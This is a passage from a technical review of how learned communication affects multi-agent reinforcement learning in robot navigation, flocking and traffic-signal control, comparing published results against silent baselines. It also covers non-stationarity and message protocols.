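Goeckner and colleagues then limited the robots' sight to 40 m, removed two robots during each run and varied the share of messages that arrived. Idleness hardly changed when only 10% arrived, but it rose sharply when none did. Robots reported their positions at most once a second, so with 10% reception a teammate still received a report about every ten seconds. That is probably often enough for robots that spend much of their time driving between places. The team that received no messages had not been retrained to work without them, so it is a poor baseline for a team that doesn't communicate.

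The rival algorithm AHPA offers a better comparison because its robots follow a nearly fixed patrol order and send messages only when a robot drops out. In tests where no robot was lost, the robots sent no messages, and AHPA sometimes beat MAGEC. When robots dropped out and the notices failed to arrive, AHPA's idleness became very high. Communication was therefore most useful when the robots faced events they could not have planned for.

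### Flocking with delayed information

In a flock, agents must match each other's velocities and keep a safe distance. In *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019) trained 100 simulated agents to imitate an expert controller, a formula that uses every agent's position and velocity. Each trained agent could sense and communicate only within a limited range, normally 1 m, and chose a new acceleration every 10 milliseconds.

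As in CommNet's recurrent version, the agents exchange one message per step and let information travel as they move. Let xᵢ(t) be six numbers that agent i computes from the relative positions and velocities of the agents it can sense. The team's lists then follow the rule

y₀(t) = x(t)

yₖ(t) = S(t) yₖ₋₁(t − 1)

where S(t) averages over each agent's neighbours at step t. The length K of the list determines how far information travels. With K = 3, each agent does the following at every step:

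1. It receives the lists that its neighbours held one step earlier.
2. It averages their first entries to get its own second entry, which describes its neighbours' surroundings 10 milliseconds ago.
3. It averages their second entries to get its own third entry, which describes the surroundings of agents two hops away 20 milliseconds ago.
4. It measures its current surroundings to get its first entry.
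5. A small neural network, the same for every agent, turns the three entries into an acceleration.
6. The agent broadcasts its new list.

Information can pass between two agents even when the links connecting them through other agents exist at different times. If agent C is in range of agent B at one step and B is in range of agent A at the next, C's information reaches A even when C and B have since lost contact. An agent moving at 3 m/s covers only 6 cm in 20 milliseconds, so the delayed information is still fairly accurate.

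The list contains 18 numbers regardless of the flock's size, because agents forward averages rather than separate reports. At 100 broadcasts a second and 32 bits per number, each agent sends 57.6 kilobits per second. As in MAGEC, people designed the messages' content, and learning affects only what an agent does with its list.

Two silent baselines use the same sensors. One is the learned controller with K = 1, which receives nothing from other agents. The other is a hand-written local controller that applies the expert's formula to the neighbours within range. Tolstaya and colleagues measured how far the agents' velocities were from agreement over each run, and varied three conditions:

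- **Speed.** With a range of 1 m, the controllers with K = 2, 3 and 4 did about ten times better than the one with K = 1. They performed similarly to each other, but K = 4 was slightly ahead at the highest initial speed of 4.5 m/s.
- **Range.** Longer lists helped most at a range of 1 m, where K = 3 and K = 4 came closest to the expert. At 4 m, the hand-written local controller did better than all the learned ones. An agent with four times the range covers sixteen times the area, so it has less need for relayed reports.
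- **Team size.** The cost per agent fell as the flock grew, and the learned controllers still worked with 150 agents.

The silent learned controller may perform worse because it imitates an expert with more information, so the hand-written controller is a useful second comparison. At a range of 1 m, the flock under the hand-written controller scattered until agents lost contact, while the flock with K = 3 stayed together. Imitation therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit of relayed information at this range, though a better silent controller might exist.

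Information from two or three hops away became more useful when the flock had to follow two leaders that flew at constant speed. The controllers had trained without leaders, and those with K = 3 and K = 4 did best. An agent can start to turn when it receives information about a leader's motion, without waiting for its immediate neighbours to turn.

Tolstaya and colleagues also simulated up to 50 quadrotors in AirSim, a more realistic simulator. The controller with K = 4 did best among the learned ones when trained in AirSim. It did worse when trained on idealised moving points, and the researchers suspect that it had adapted too closely to the simpler physics. In both simulators, a small, fast group sometimes flew out of range of the rest and continued as a separate flock because messages could no longer reach it.

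Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network* that relying on delayed reports from distant agents can itself cause a flock to split into small clusters. Their controller, also trained by imitation, uses the past states of immediate neighbours as well as the delayed states of distant agents.

### Robots with separate networks

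Most of these teams share one network, which makes it hard for similar robots to take different roles. In *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) compared GPPO, in which all robots share one set of weights, with HetGPPO, in which each robot has its own. Both methods use PPO, and in both, robots exchange one round of messages with their neighbours. The policies and critics use only local observations and messages, so HetGPPO needs no central critic and could train wherever robots can communicate.

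With separate networks, each robot may encode and interpret messages in its own way, so swapping two robots creates a new situation that the team has to learn.

Separate weights can also make messages less necessary. In one task, a heavy and a light robot earn reward for the speed of the faster one and lose some for the energy they use. The best plan is for the light robot to move and the heavy one to stay still. HetGPPO learned this plan, and its robots' actions did not depend on any observation, so messages contributed nothing to the finished policy. GPPO's robots had to work out their roles by comparing velocities shared through messages. They also found a good solution, but observation noise sometimes made the wrong robot move.

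In another task, two identical robots meet in a corridor too narrow for both, and one must pull into a recess to let the other pass. HetGPPO learned this in 20 training iterations and GPPO in about 300. Robots with separate networks can again learn in advance which one gives way, while robots with a shared network have to decide from their positions and velocities.

Sometimes the shared network cannot solve the task at all. In one task, two robots of different sizes, joined by a rigid link, had to pass through a wall with one large gap and one small one. Their observations and messages did not include their sizes, so GPPO's robots could not determine which gap each should take and never got through. HetGPPO's robots got through because each robot's weights could adapt to its size. Including each robot's size in the messages might have solved the problem for GPPO too.

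Bettini and colleagues did not train either system without communication. Their results therefore show how much separate networks help agents that communicate, but not how much the communication itself helps.

### On real robots

Real robots, unlike most simulated ones, run their networks at slightly different times and share a radio channel. Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, built software to find out how these differences affect a trained team. It can run the same policy in four ways:

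- in one program on a central computer;
- as separate programs on a central computer, each with its own timing;
- on the robots' own computers, with messages sent through a Wi-Fi router;
- on the robots' own computers, with messages sent directly between robots.

If performance drops from one arrangement to the next, the experimenter can tell whether to blame timing, onboard computing or the direct radio links.

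Blumenkamp and colleagues first measured the radio links between five small computers placed 2 to 10 m apart. By default, the software sent a separate copy of each message to every receiver, and the Wi-Fi hardware resent each unacknowledged copy up to seven times. At 200 messages a second, the extra traffic caused so much interference that only 44% of messages arrived. Even at 20 a second, some delays exceeded the time between actions. Broadcasting each message once to all receivers, with only one hardware retry, worked better. About 84% of messages arrived within 20 milliseconds, and the rest never arrived.

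If losses are independent, a robot at this rate receives messages from all four teammates only about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), and information that travels two hops arrives 71% of the time. The loss is much lower than the 90% in some simulated tests of unreliable channels, but a robot in a small team still routinely acts without some of its teammates' messages.

Five wheeled robots communicated over direct radio links as they drove through a narrow passage and regrouped on the other side. Blumenkamp and colleagues describe this as the first real-world deployment of graph neural network policies on a team without central control. The robots still depended on an external tracking system, which measured their positions and sent them the measurements over a separate network.

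Bettini and colleagues tested their corridor task in simulation and on two real robots. In simulation, both GPPO and HetGPPO finished all ten runs within 15 seconds. On the real robots, HetGPPO did as well as before, but GPPO finished only five of ten runs within the 60 seconds allowed. The GPPO robots kept switching which one should give way because they relied on estimated velocities to choose their roles. Those estimates were noisy on the real robots, so messages could carry wrong information even when they arrived on time.

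Chen and colleagues tested their flocking controller on a group of Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadrotors. The drones flocked, followed a leader and avoided obstacles.

### When messages gained most and least

A message is valuable in navigation if it gives an agent more time to react. Two agents flying straight at each other, each at 3 m/s, cover a gap of 1 m in a sixth of a second, or about 17 of Tolstaya and colleagues' control steps. With a range of 4 m they have about 67 steps, which helps explain why relayed information mattered so much less at that range. Real delays reduce the benefit. If each hop took 20 milliseconds, as it can over Blumenkamp and colleagues' radios, two hops would take about a quarter of the time available at 1 m.

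Other information remains hidden however far an agent can see. A robot on the grid can see a neighbour approaching without knowing where that neighbour is going, and this matters more often as the number of robots grows. Similarly, a patrolling robot cannot easily detect the loss of a distant robot without a message.

Messages helped least where agents could agree on a plan in advance, as AHPA's robots did on their patrol order and HetGPPO's robots did on their roles. Messages also could not help when a group had flown out of range or when no agent had sensed the relevant obstacle.

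The size of the gain is less certain than these conditions. The clearest comparisons, on the grid and in the flock, used imitation learning, which can weaken the silent team. The studies of InforMARL, MAGEC and GPPO used reinforcement learning, but none included a silent team trained separately with the same sensors. Blumenkamp and Prorok's results give some idea of the gain under reinforcement learning. Their cooperative teams' returns were 6% to 36% higher with messages than without, depending on the task.

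## Traffic: crossing junctions and timing signals

Traffic studies often include teams that don't communicate, which the navigation studies lack. The traffic studies cover two different tasks. In the traffic-junction benchmark, each agent is a car that brakes or advances on a small grid. In signal control, each agent is a set of traffic lights, and the cars follow the signals. The car agents need information about the next few steps, whereas the traffic-light agents need information about queues that build up over minutes.

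### The junction game

Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced the benchmark to test CommNet. In the standard version, two roads cross on a 14 × 14 grid. At each step, a new car may enter from each of the four directions, up to a limit of ten cars at a time. Each car has a fixed route and two actions: advance one cell or brake. It sees the identity, position and route of any car in the surrounding 3 × 3 square, but it can exchange messages with every car on the grid. The team's reward at each step is

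r = −10C − 0.01 Σ τᵢ, summed over all cars i on the grid

Here C is the number of collisions (cars that overlap in one cell), and τᵢ is the number of steps since car i arrived. A car that crosses 14 cells without stopping reduces the team's reward by 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 14) = 1.05, and one extra step reduces it by another 0.15. Braking once therefore raises the team's expected reward if it delays no other car and lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1.5 percentage points.

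An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if any collision occurs. This measure does not include delay, so a team could improve its score by driving more cautiously.

The narrow view makes stopping risky. Suppose car A brakes for a car that is about to cross in front of it. Car B, directly behind A, sees A but not the crossing car. If B advances, it hits A. A message from A could prevent this. Without one, B has to keep its distance or guess.

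### How much memory achieves without messages

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried each system with a network without memory, a simple recurrent network, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. The table gives failure rates averaged over five runs.

| System | No memory | Simple recurrent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 20.6% | 19.5% | 9.4% |
| Discrete messages | 15.8% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
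| One large network controlling all cars | 12.5% | 34.8% | 4.8% |
| CommNet | 2.2% | 7.6% | 1.6% |

Among agents without memory, CommNet's messages cut the failure rate by 18.4 percentage points. Giving the silent team an LSTM cut it by 11.2 points, and adding messages to the LSTM cut it by another 7.8. The LSTM version of CommNet therefore had a failure rate 19 points lower than the memoryless silent team's, but that difference combines the effects of messages and memory. The memoryless silent team's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the exact share due to memory is uncertain.

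The single large network receives every car's observation, so in principle it can do at least as well as CommNet. It did worse than CommNet with all three kinds of network, and with the simple recurrent kind it did worse than cars that did not communicate. A trained network that pools all observations can therefore perform much worse than communicating cars could.

Messages became more useful as the cars' view shrank. Even when cars could not see each other, those using CommNet avoided collisions in about 90% of episodes. Cars that know their own positions and routes can share this information to make up for the missing view.

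Most of the messages that CommNet's cars sent were close to zero. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran the game with only two cars, the cars sent some distinctive messages from particular places on the road, and these coincided with the other car braking where the two might collide. The cars had also learned a priority rule under which cars coming from the left never gave way. Cars that cannot communicate could learn such a rule too, so not all of this coordination depends on messages.

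### Four junctions and a second round

The hard version has four connected junctions on an 18 × 18 grid, with up to 20 cars. With simple recurrent networks, the silent team failed in 26.9% of episodes and CommNet in 22.5%, or 21.1% when its messages were limited to nearby cars. These gaps are smaller than the standard deviation of about 6 points for the silent team and CommNet, so they are weak evidence that communication helps.

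Das and colleagues found a much larger benefit with TarMAC, which uses attention to weigh each message. The table gives success rates, including those on an easy map with two crossing one-way roads and at most five cars.

| System | Easy map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% | 97.1% |

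On the hard map, the second round cut failures from 15.4% to 2.9%, and a third brought no further gain. Longer messages helped much less. Messages of a single number did almost as well as messages of 64 numbers.

The second round lets a car respond to the messages it received in the first. It does not extend their reach, because every car already receives every other car's message in the first round. In the example above, the crossing car can signal in the first round that it will not stop, and A can tell B in the second that it will brake. A longer first message from A could not include this decision, because A had not yet made it.

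In theory, B could predict that decision from everyone's observations, but TarMAC blends the messages, which makes such details hard to recover. The second round also gives each car an extra layer of computation, and Das and colleagues did not test a team that had this layer but no communication. Some of the 12.5-point gain may therefore come from the larger network.

Results from the two papers cannot be pooled. CommNet's 2.2% failure rate is for one junction, while TarMAC's 97.1% success rate is for four. Even on the same map, the papers used different networks and training methods. The uncertainties differ too, since the CommNet paper reports standard deviations and the TarMAC paper reports standard errors. With five runs, a standard error is smaller than the standard deviation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, so the ±3.2 points for one-round TarMAC on the hard map correspond to a standard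 deviation of about 7.

### Signals and the MaxPressure rule

Each action of a traffic light is a phase, a set of movements that can safely have a green light together, such as straight-ahead traffic from north and south. *CoLight* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical setup, in which each light observes its current phase and the number of vehicles on each lane connected to its junction, then chooses the phase for the next few seconds. Its reward is minus the total length of the queues on its incoming lanes. Wei and colleagues use queues because travel time, which they want to reduce, is hard to optimise directly.

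Each light therefore receives its own reward, whereas the agents in a Dec-POMDP share one. It can learn from a message that traffic is coming, but it receives no direct reward for preventing a queue at a neighbouring light.

Learned controllers compete with a simple rule called MaxPressure, which needs no training. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace it to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks. For vehicles on road l that want to enter road m, it computes

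w(l, m) = x(l, m) − Σ r(m, p) x(m, p), summed over the roads p that follow m

where x(l, m) is the number of vehicles making that movement and r(m, p) is the share of vehicles on m that continue to p. The light turns green for the phase whose movements have the greatest combined need.

Suppose all traffic goes straight on and every movement can flow at the same rate. Ten northbound cars are waiting to enter a road that already has a queue of eight, so their weight is 2. Six eastbound cars are waiting to enter a road with a queue of one, so their weight is 5. MaxPressure gives the eastbound cars the green light, because most of the northbound cars would only join another queue.

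In the standard traffic model, this rule keeps queues from growing without limit at any level of demand the network can serve. The model assumes that roads have unlimited space, that every turning movement has its own queue and that cars reach the next queue instantly. On real streets, a full road can block the junction behind it. Al Asif and colleagues also point out that the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to learned controllers that use pressure as a reward or an input.

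MaxPressure uses data on the queues on the next road, which may have to come from the neighbouring junction's detectors. But engineers decide what data the junctions exchange and how the signals use it.

### CoLight: attention between junctions

CoLight adds learned attention between nearby junctions. At each decision, it works as follows:

1. A shared encoder turns each junction's observation into a vector hⱼ.
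2. Light i scores each junction j in its neighbourhood, including itself, with eᵢⱼ = (hᵢWₜ)·(hⱼWₛ), where Wₜ and Wₛ are learned matrices.
3. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ.
4. The light adds up the vectors hⱼ, each multiplied by its weight and another learned matrix, and applies a further layer to the total.
5. It does this with five separate sets of attention weights and averages the results before that further layer.
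6. A final layer estimates the return for each phase, and Q-learning trains the whole network.

As in other graph networks, all lights share weights and the order of the neighbours does not matter. Wei and colleagues argue that a fixed order such as east, west, north, south causes problems for a shared network, because one junction's busiest neighbours may be to the east and west and another's to the north and south. But the sum does not record which neighbour a queue belongs to, so the light's estimates would not change if its northern and eastern neighbours swapped observations.

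Wei and colleagues simulated 16 junctions in Hangzhou, 12 in Jinan and 196 in New York. They reconstructed traffic from roadside cameras in the Chinese cities and from taxi trips in New York. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Controller | Hangzhou | Jinan | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 729 | 870 | 1,950 |
| MaxPressure | 422 | 361 | 1,633 |
| Silent learners with separate networks | 345 | 326 | – |
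| Silent learners with a shared network | 395 | 729 | 1,973 |
| Shared network plus neighbours' raw readings | 1,053 | 1,168 | 2,281 |
| Graph convolution, with no learned attention | 768 | 626 | 1,876 |
| CoLight | 297 | 291 | 1,459 |

CoLight cut travel time by 14% in Hangzhou and 11% in Jinan compared with the better silent learners. CoLight's agents share a network, and compared with silent learners that also shared one, it cut travel time in Jinan by 60%, mostly because those learners did so badly there. In New York, Wei and colleagues could not train 196 separate networks at once, and the only silent learners in the comparison were slower than fixed timing, so CoLight's gain over good silent learners there is unknown.

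The choice of neighbours mattered about as much as communication. CoLight's main version uses the nearest junctions by distance. When Wei and colleagues chose them by the number of road links, the average travel time in Jinan rose to 341 seconds, longer than with agents that learned separately without communicating. Travel times were shortest with five junctions in each neighbourhood, including the light's own. Learning took longer with larger neighbourhoods.

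### Junctions that learn to send bits

Lights in CoLight share vectors of real numbers, whereas *Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Emergent Communication* (Gupta, Hazra and Dukkipati, 2020) trains lights to send strings of bits along the road network. Each light receives a camera-like image of its own junction, which shows at most eight queued vehicles per road. The images do not overlap, so traffic between junctions is often invisible. Every second, each light sends its neighbours a message, which arrives one second later. Attention combines the incoming messages, a recurrent network retains information from them, and the light picks a phase every five seconds. The lights train with the Gumbel-softmax.

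On networks of 10 and 28 junctions, this system earned more reward than independent learners, fixed timing, and a rule that switches the lights when queues pass a threshold. It also beat a version in which lights sent neighbours the quantities used to compute the reward, such as the number of waiting vehicles and their waiting times. That version did better than the systems without communication.

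To check that the improvement was not due to the training algorithm, Gupta and colleagues trained the same system with every message replaced by zeros. This lowered the final reward by about 85 points, a large loss for a system that normally scored −65. The zeroed-message system is a fairer baseline without communication than the independent learners.

Gupta and colleagues also made one light ignore its own image, so it had to rely on messages. The average reward fell only to −75, but it fell to −170 when a neighbouring light also ignored its image. They conclude that the first light had learned to get the information it needed from its neighbours. However, they did not test a light with neither an image nor messages, which might also do reasonably well on a fixed cycle.

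Closed roads caused more trouble. With one random road blocked, lights trained on an unchanging network scored about −177, while lights trained on 25 variants of the network scored about −55.

Gupta and colleagues did not compare their system with MaxPressure.

### Stronger baselines and bigger networks

Later comparisons are less favourable to CoLight. In *CoordLight*, Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested many controllers on seven sets of traffic demand in the same three cities. The demand differed from the 2019 experiments, so the two papers' travel times cannot be compared. The table includes MPLight, whose lights share a neural network but exchange no messages. For both MPLight and CoLight, the table gives results with a richer description of local traffic, which adds the current phase and the number of vehicles close enough to pass during the next green light. Times are in seconds.

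| Demand set | MaxPressure | CoLight | MPLight, richer input | CoLight, richer input | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 | 274 | 276 | 250 | 254 | 199 |
| Jinan 2 | 245 | 237 | 231 | 234 | 198 |
| Jinan 3 | 246 | 278 | 228 | 245 | 191 |
| Hangzhou 1 | 289 | 271 | 285 | 270 | 248 |
| Hangzhou 2 | 349 | 297 | 297 | 309 | 251 |
| New York 1 | 1,180 | 1,222 | 1,305 | 1,025 | 748 |
| New York 2 | 1,536 | 1,476 | – | – | 1,039 |

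MaxPressure beat the original CoLight on three of the seven datasets. With the richer input, MPLight, which does not communicate, beat CoLight on four of six, but its travel time in New York was 27% longer than CoLight's. Information from neighbours may therefore matter more in a large network. The two systems also differ in their rewards and network designs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of communication either.

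CoordLight had the shortest or joint shortest times throughout. Each light uses attention to combine its neighbours' states, and its critic also receives their actions during training. But CoordLight also gives each light more detailed data on local traffic, including the vehicles entering and leaving and the position of the first moving one. Replacing this data with simple vehicle counts made it clearly worse on the busier Hangzhou set. Removing the network that combines neighbours' states also worsened performance, but that network provides memory too, so the test does not show how much the neighbours' information contributed.

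CoordLight's lead over some other learners is also much smaller than its lead over CoLight. On the first New York set, it was 39% faster than CoLight but only 3% faster than SocialLight. SocialLight trains each light by estimating its contribution to traffic in its neighbourhood, so better credit assignment can bring large gains in this task. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each demand set and tested it on the same set, so the results provide little evidence about performance in unfamiliar traffic. They also counted unfinished trips as ending when the hour-long simulation stopped, which understates delays on congested networks.

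Results for MaxPressure depend heavily on its settings. In *LightSim* (2026), MaxPressure scored −24.6 per step at a single junction when it could change phase after five seconds, compared with −13.9 for fixed timing and −5.2 for a learned controller. The poor result may be due to time lost on yellow lights when the phase changes often. In another test in the same paper, MaxPressure ranked first. *CoSLight* (2024) reports better scores for CoLight than for MaxPressure in five comparisons.

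A learned controller can beat conventional signals without communicating with other junctions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11% to 32% less delay at one simulated junction than with optimised signals that respond to detectors. Beating conventional signals across a whole city is therefore weak evidence that communication helps. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) describes a learned controller that takes account of congestion several junctions upstream. In simulation, it cut total travel time by up to 19% compared with the city's signal plan. A learned controller of the same design but without communication would be a better baseline for judging how much the upstream information helps.

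### Learned messages or more sensor readings?

In CoLight, sending learned vectors is nearly equivalent to sending raw readings. A neighbour's vector depends only on its current observation, and all lights use the same encoder, so a light that received its neighbours' raw readings could compute their vectors itself and choose the same phase. The vectors also save little bandwidth. *TinyLight* (2022), which reimplemented CoLight, lists 34 input numbers per junction and a vector of 32. CoLight's advantage over the network that received raw readings in a fixed order therefore comes from how it combines the information, and is not evidence that the lights learned a useful code.

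The 2020 study comes closer to testing learned messages, because its bits outperformed a fixed exchange of traffic measurements. But the bits could include details from the images that the measurements left out, such as vehicles that had just crossed and were heading for the next junction. A stricter test would compare lights that share the learned bits with lights that share their full image vectors, to see how much of the performance the bits preserve.

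The value of messages also depends on how much a light can observe for itself. CoLight's lights count all vehicles on the connected lanes, which are 300 m long in its artificial networks. A car travelling at 10 m/s takes 30 seconds to cover that distance, so a light has plenty of warning without messages from its neighbours. The lights in the 2020 study observe only a small area around the junction, which may be why blank messages harmed their performance so much.

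Some newer controllers skip the learned code altogether. *CoLLMLight* (2025) gives language-model agents their neighbours' traffic observations directly.

### On real streets

Chen, Fang and Sadeh wrote in *The Real Deal* (2022) that nobody had yet deployed a signal controller trained by reinforcement learning. Street trials of simpler methods have been small. According to Al Asif and colleagues, a version of MaxPressure cut travel time by about 4% at one junction in Jerusalem, compared with the earlier fixed timing. A related controller at seven junctions in India and Indonesia cut delay on individual approaches by at most 12% to 30%.

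An AI controller has run the signals at a busy junction in San Anselmo, California, since August 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that time spent in traffic there fell by about 30%. The system tracks road users, simulates what would happen next up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. The trial covered only one junction, so it could not test communication between lights.

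Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the first deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning on a real motorway. Since March 2024, 67 controllers have set speed limits, rather than traffic signals, along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. They made about 35 million decisions in the first six months, and preliminary data showed a 26% lower crash rate.

Neighbouring signals exchange messages in SURTRAC, a deployed system, but engineers specified the format. *The Real Deal* adds that bandwidth is unlikely to be a problem for most cities, whereas weak connections often lose or delay data. On such connections, a compact learned code would save bandwidth, which cities rarely lack, but the signals would still need a way to handle missing messages.

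## Whether communication helps when every agent is still learning

When two neighbouring traffic lights learn at the same time, each keeps changing the traffic that reaches the other. One may adapt to a stream of cars that arrives every minute, and then the other may learn a new timing that breaks up the stream. Many researchers recommend communication to remedy this non-stationarity. Whether it works depends on what the messages contain, and few experiments separate this benefit from the other benefits of messages.

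### Why knowing the state is not enough

Suppose every agent sees the full state s, so nothing is hidden. Agent i picks an action aᵢ while its teammates pick a joint action a₋ᵢ. Chu, Chinchali and Katti (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*, write the transition probabilities that agent i faces as an average over its teammates' choices:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), s′), summed over the teammates' joint actions a₋ᵢ

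The transition function T is fixed by the task, but the weights π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), which are the probabilities with which the teammates currently choose each joint action, change as the teammates learn. Pᵢ therefore changes too, even though agent i observes the full state. The agent's expected reward for each action is an average with the same weights, so it also changes.

Partial observability is a separate difficulty because it leaves agent i unsure of the state s. Teammates can reduce this uncertainty by sharing their observations. The shared observations also help agent i predict its teammates' actions, but only while the teammates keep responding to those observations in the same way. Once they learn a new response, agent i's predictions are out of date, no matter how much it observes.

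Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, derive an upper limit on how much changes in some agents' policies can affect the other agents' return. The limit grows with the KL divergence between the old and new policies and contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so small policy changes could have a large effect in long tasks. This suggests that agents can reduce the effect without exchanging messages by changing their policies in smaller steps, as PPO encourages.

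### A matching game

In a game with a single state, an agent always knows the state, but what it learns can still become outdated as its partner learns. Two agents play Left or Right at the same time, and the team scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. At first the partner plays Left with probability 0.9, so the agent learns to play Left. As the partner keeps learning, that probability falls to 0.2, and the agent's expected score is now 0.2 for Left and 0.8 for Right.

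Old data can prolong the mistake. If the agent estimates each action's value from equal amounts of experience from before and after the change, it gets 0.55 for Left and 0.45 for Right, so it keeps choosing Left, which is now the wrong action.

The table shows how much different messages would help.

| What the agent receives | Rule it learns at first | Value at first | Value of the same rule after the change | Best value after relearning |
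|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or the state | Play Left | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The partner's action probabilities | Play the partner's likelier action | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The partner's chosen action | Match the message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The partner's chosen action, but the partner later swaps its symbols | Match the message | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, a message m replaces the weights in the formula with π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, m), the probabilities of the teammates' actions given the state and the message. If the message always identifies the chosen action, that action has probability 1 and all others have probability 0, whatever the teammates' policies are. The value of "match the message" therefore stays at 1 throughout training.

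In a learned protocol, however, symbols have no fixed meanings. If the partner swaps its symbols for Left and Right, the value of matching the message falls from 1 to 0, a larger drop than the fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without messages. A protocol that changes during training therefore adds another source of instability.

Announcing actions also requires one agent to commit first. If one agent announces Left and the other Right, and both then switch to match, they still fail. In a task with many steps, agents that announce only their current action still don't know what their teammates will do later, so their estimates of long-run return can go out of date.

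### What the surveys show

In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019) review five groups of remedies for non-stationarity: central critics, decentralised techniques such as self-play, models of other agents, meta-learning (which prepares a network to adapt quickly) and communication. They argue that agents can stabilise training by exchanging information about their observations, actions and intentions.

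To support communication as a remedy for unstable training, Papoudakis and colleagues describe CommNet, IC3Net, RIAL, DIAL and two related systems. They explain how these systems exchange messages but report no measurement of whether the messages made training more stable. All six can give agents information they cannot observe themselves, which alone could explain higher scores. Papoudakis and colleagues do cite a more direct test of a different remedy. In one StarCraft task, independent Q-learning improved significantly when researchers reweighted old experience to account for changes in the other agents' policies.

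Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues call communication a major solution to both partial observability and non-stationarity, but their survey contains no experiment on non-stationarity. The main benefit they describe is a broader view of the environment, which addresses partial observability. They credit centralised information when explaining how training methods reduce non-stationarity.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Meets Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also recommend communication for both problems. They suggest that agents can adapt to a changing environment by basing their actions on shared observations. But as the matching game shows, an agent can know the full state and still choose the wrong action when its partner's policy changes.

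### Policy fingerprints

Agents can instead tell each other about their policies. *A Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Passage of Emergency Vehicles* (2021) uses policy fingerprints, which are the action probabilities that neighbouring agents used at the previous step. For example, a traffic light with five phases might send its neighbours the fingerprint (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05). The paper traces the idea to earlier work on multi-agent Q-learning.

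These numbers describe only the part of the light's policy that applies in one situation. If they change, the light may have learned something new, or the traffic may be different. A receiver that also has information about the sender's traffic has a better chance of telling which.

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) gives each light its neighbours' fingerprints and observations, and uses a spatial discount α to reduce the influence of other lights' rewards and observations. In Chu and colleagues' later version, a reward d links away is multiplied by αᵈ. With α = 0.5, a neighbour's queue counts half as much as the light's own, and a queue two links away counts a quarter as much. The 2019 system, MA2C, did better than independent learners on a large artificial grid and a real street network. But it added the fingerprints, the neighbours'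 observations and the discount together, so this comparison does not show how much the fingerprints contributed.

Chu and colleagues built fingerprints into a learned protocol called NeurComm. At step t, agent i sends its neighbours

mᵢ(t) = (sᵢ(t), πᵢ(t − 1), hᵢ(t − 1))

Each agent's message contains its current observation, its action probabilities from the previous step and its memory vector. Chu and colleagues include the observation to improve observability and the probabilities to reduce non-stationarity. The receiver encodes the three kinds of information separately and concatenates the results, whereas CommNet averages incoming messages and DIAL sums them. A recurrent network then updates the receiver's memory, which its policy uses to choose an action.

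NeurComm was tested on traffic lights in a simulated 5 × 5 grid of junctions and in a model of 28 junctions in Monaco. Each light chose a phase every five seconds for an hour of peak traffic, and its penalty was the total length of the queues on its incoming lanes. The second task was cooperative cruise control, in which connected cars adjust their speeds. NeurComm learned more efficiently than existing communication protocols and controlled the systems better. A suitable spatial discount also improved learning in methods that did not communicate, so changing the reward could reduce part of the difficulty.

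NeurComm's lead over other protocols is only indirect evidence that fingerprints help. NeurComm differs from CommNet and DIAL in how it combines messages as well as in what it sends, so comparing it with either one cannot isolate their effect. It also shares observations, which would be useful even if every neighbour's policy were fixed.

### Sharing plans

In the matching game, the partner's chosen action is more useful than its probabilities. Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let agents send a summary of the actions they expect to take. Each agent produces it as follows:

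1. It predicts its teammates' actions from its own observation.
2. It predicts its next observation from those actions and its own.
3. It uses its current policy to choose an action for the imagined observation.
4. It repeats these steps until it has a five-step trajectory, which starts with its actual observation and action.
5. It uses attention to compress the trajectory into three to five numbers, which its teammates receive at the next step.

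The plan comes from the agent's current policy, so it changes when the policy does. Kim and colleagues compared this method with a MADDPG team that did not communicate and with four other forms of communication, all with the same underlying training method. They tested on versions of predator-prey, navigation and the traffic junction, with ten runs each.

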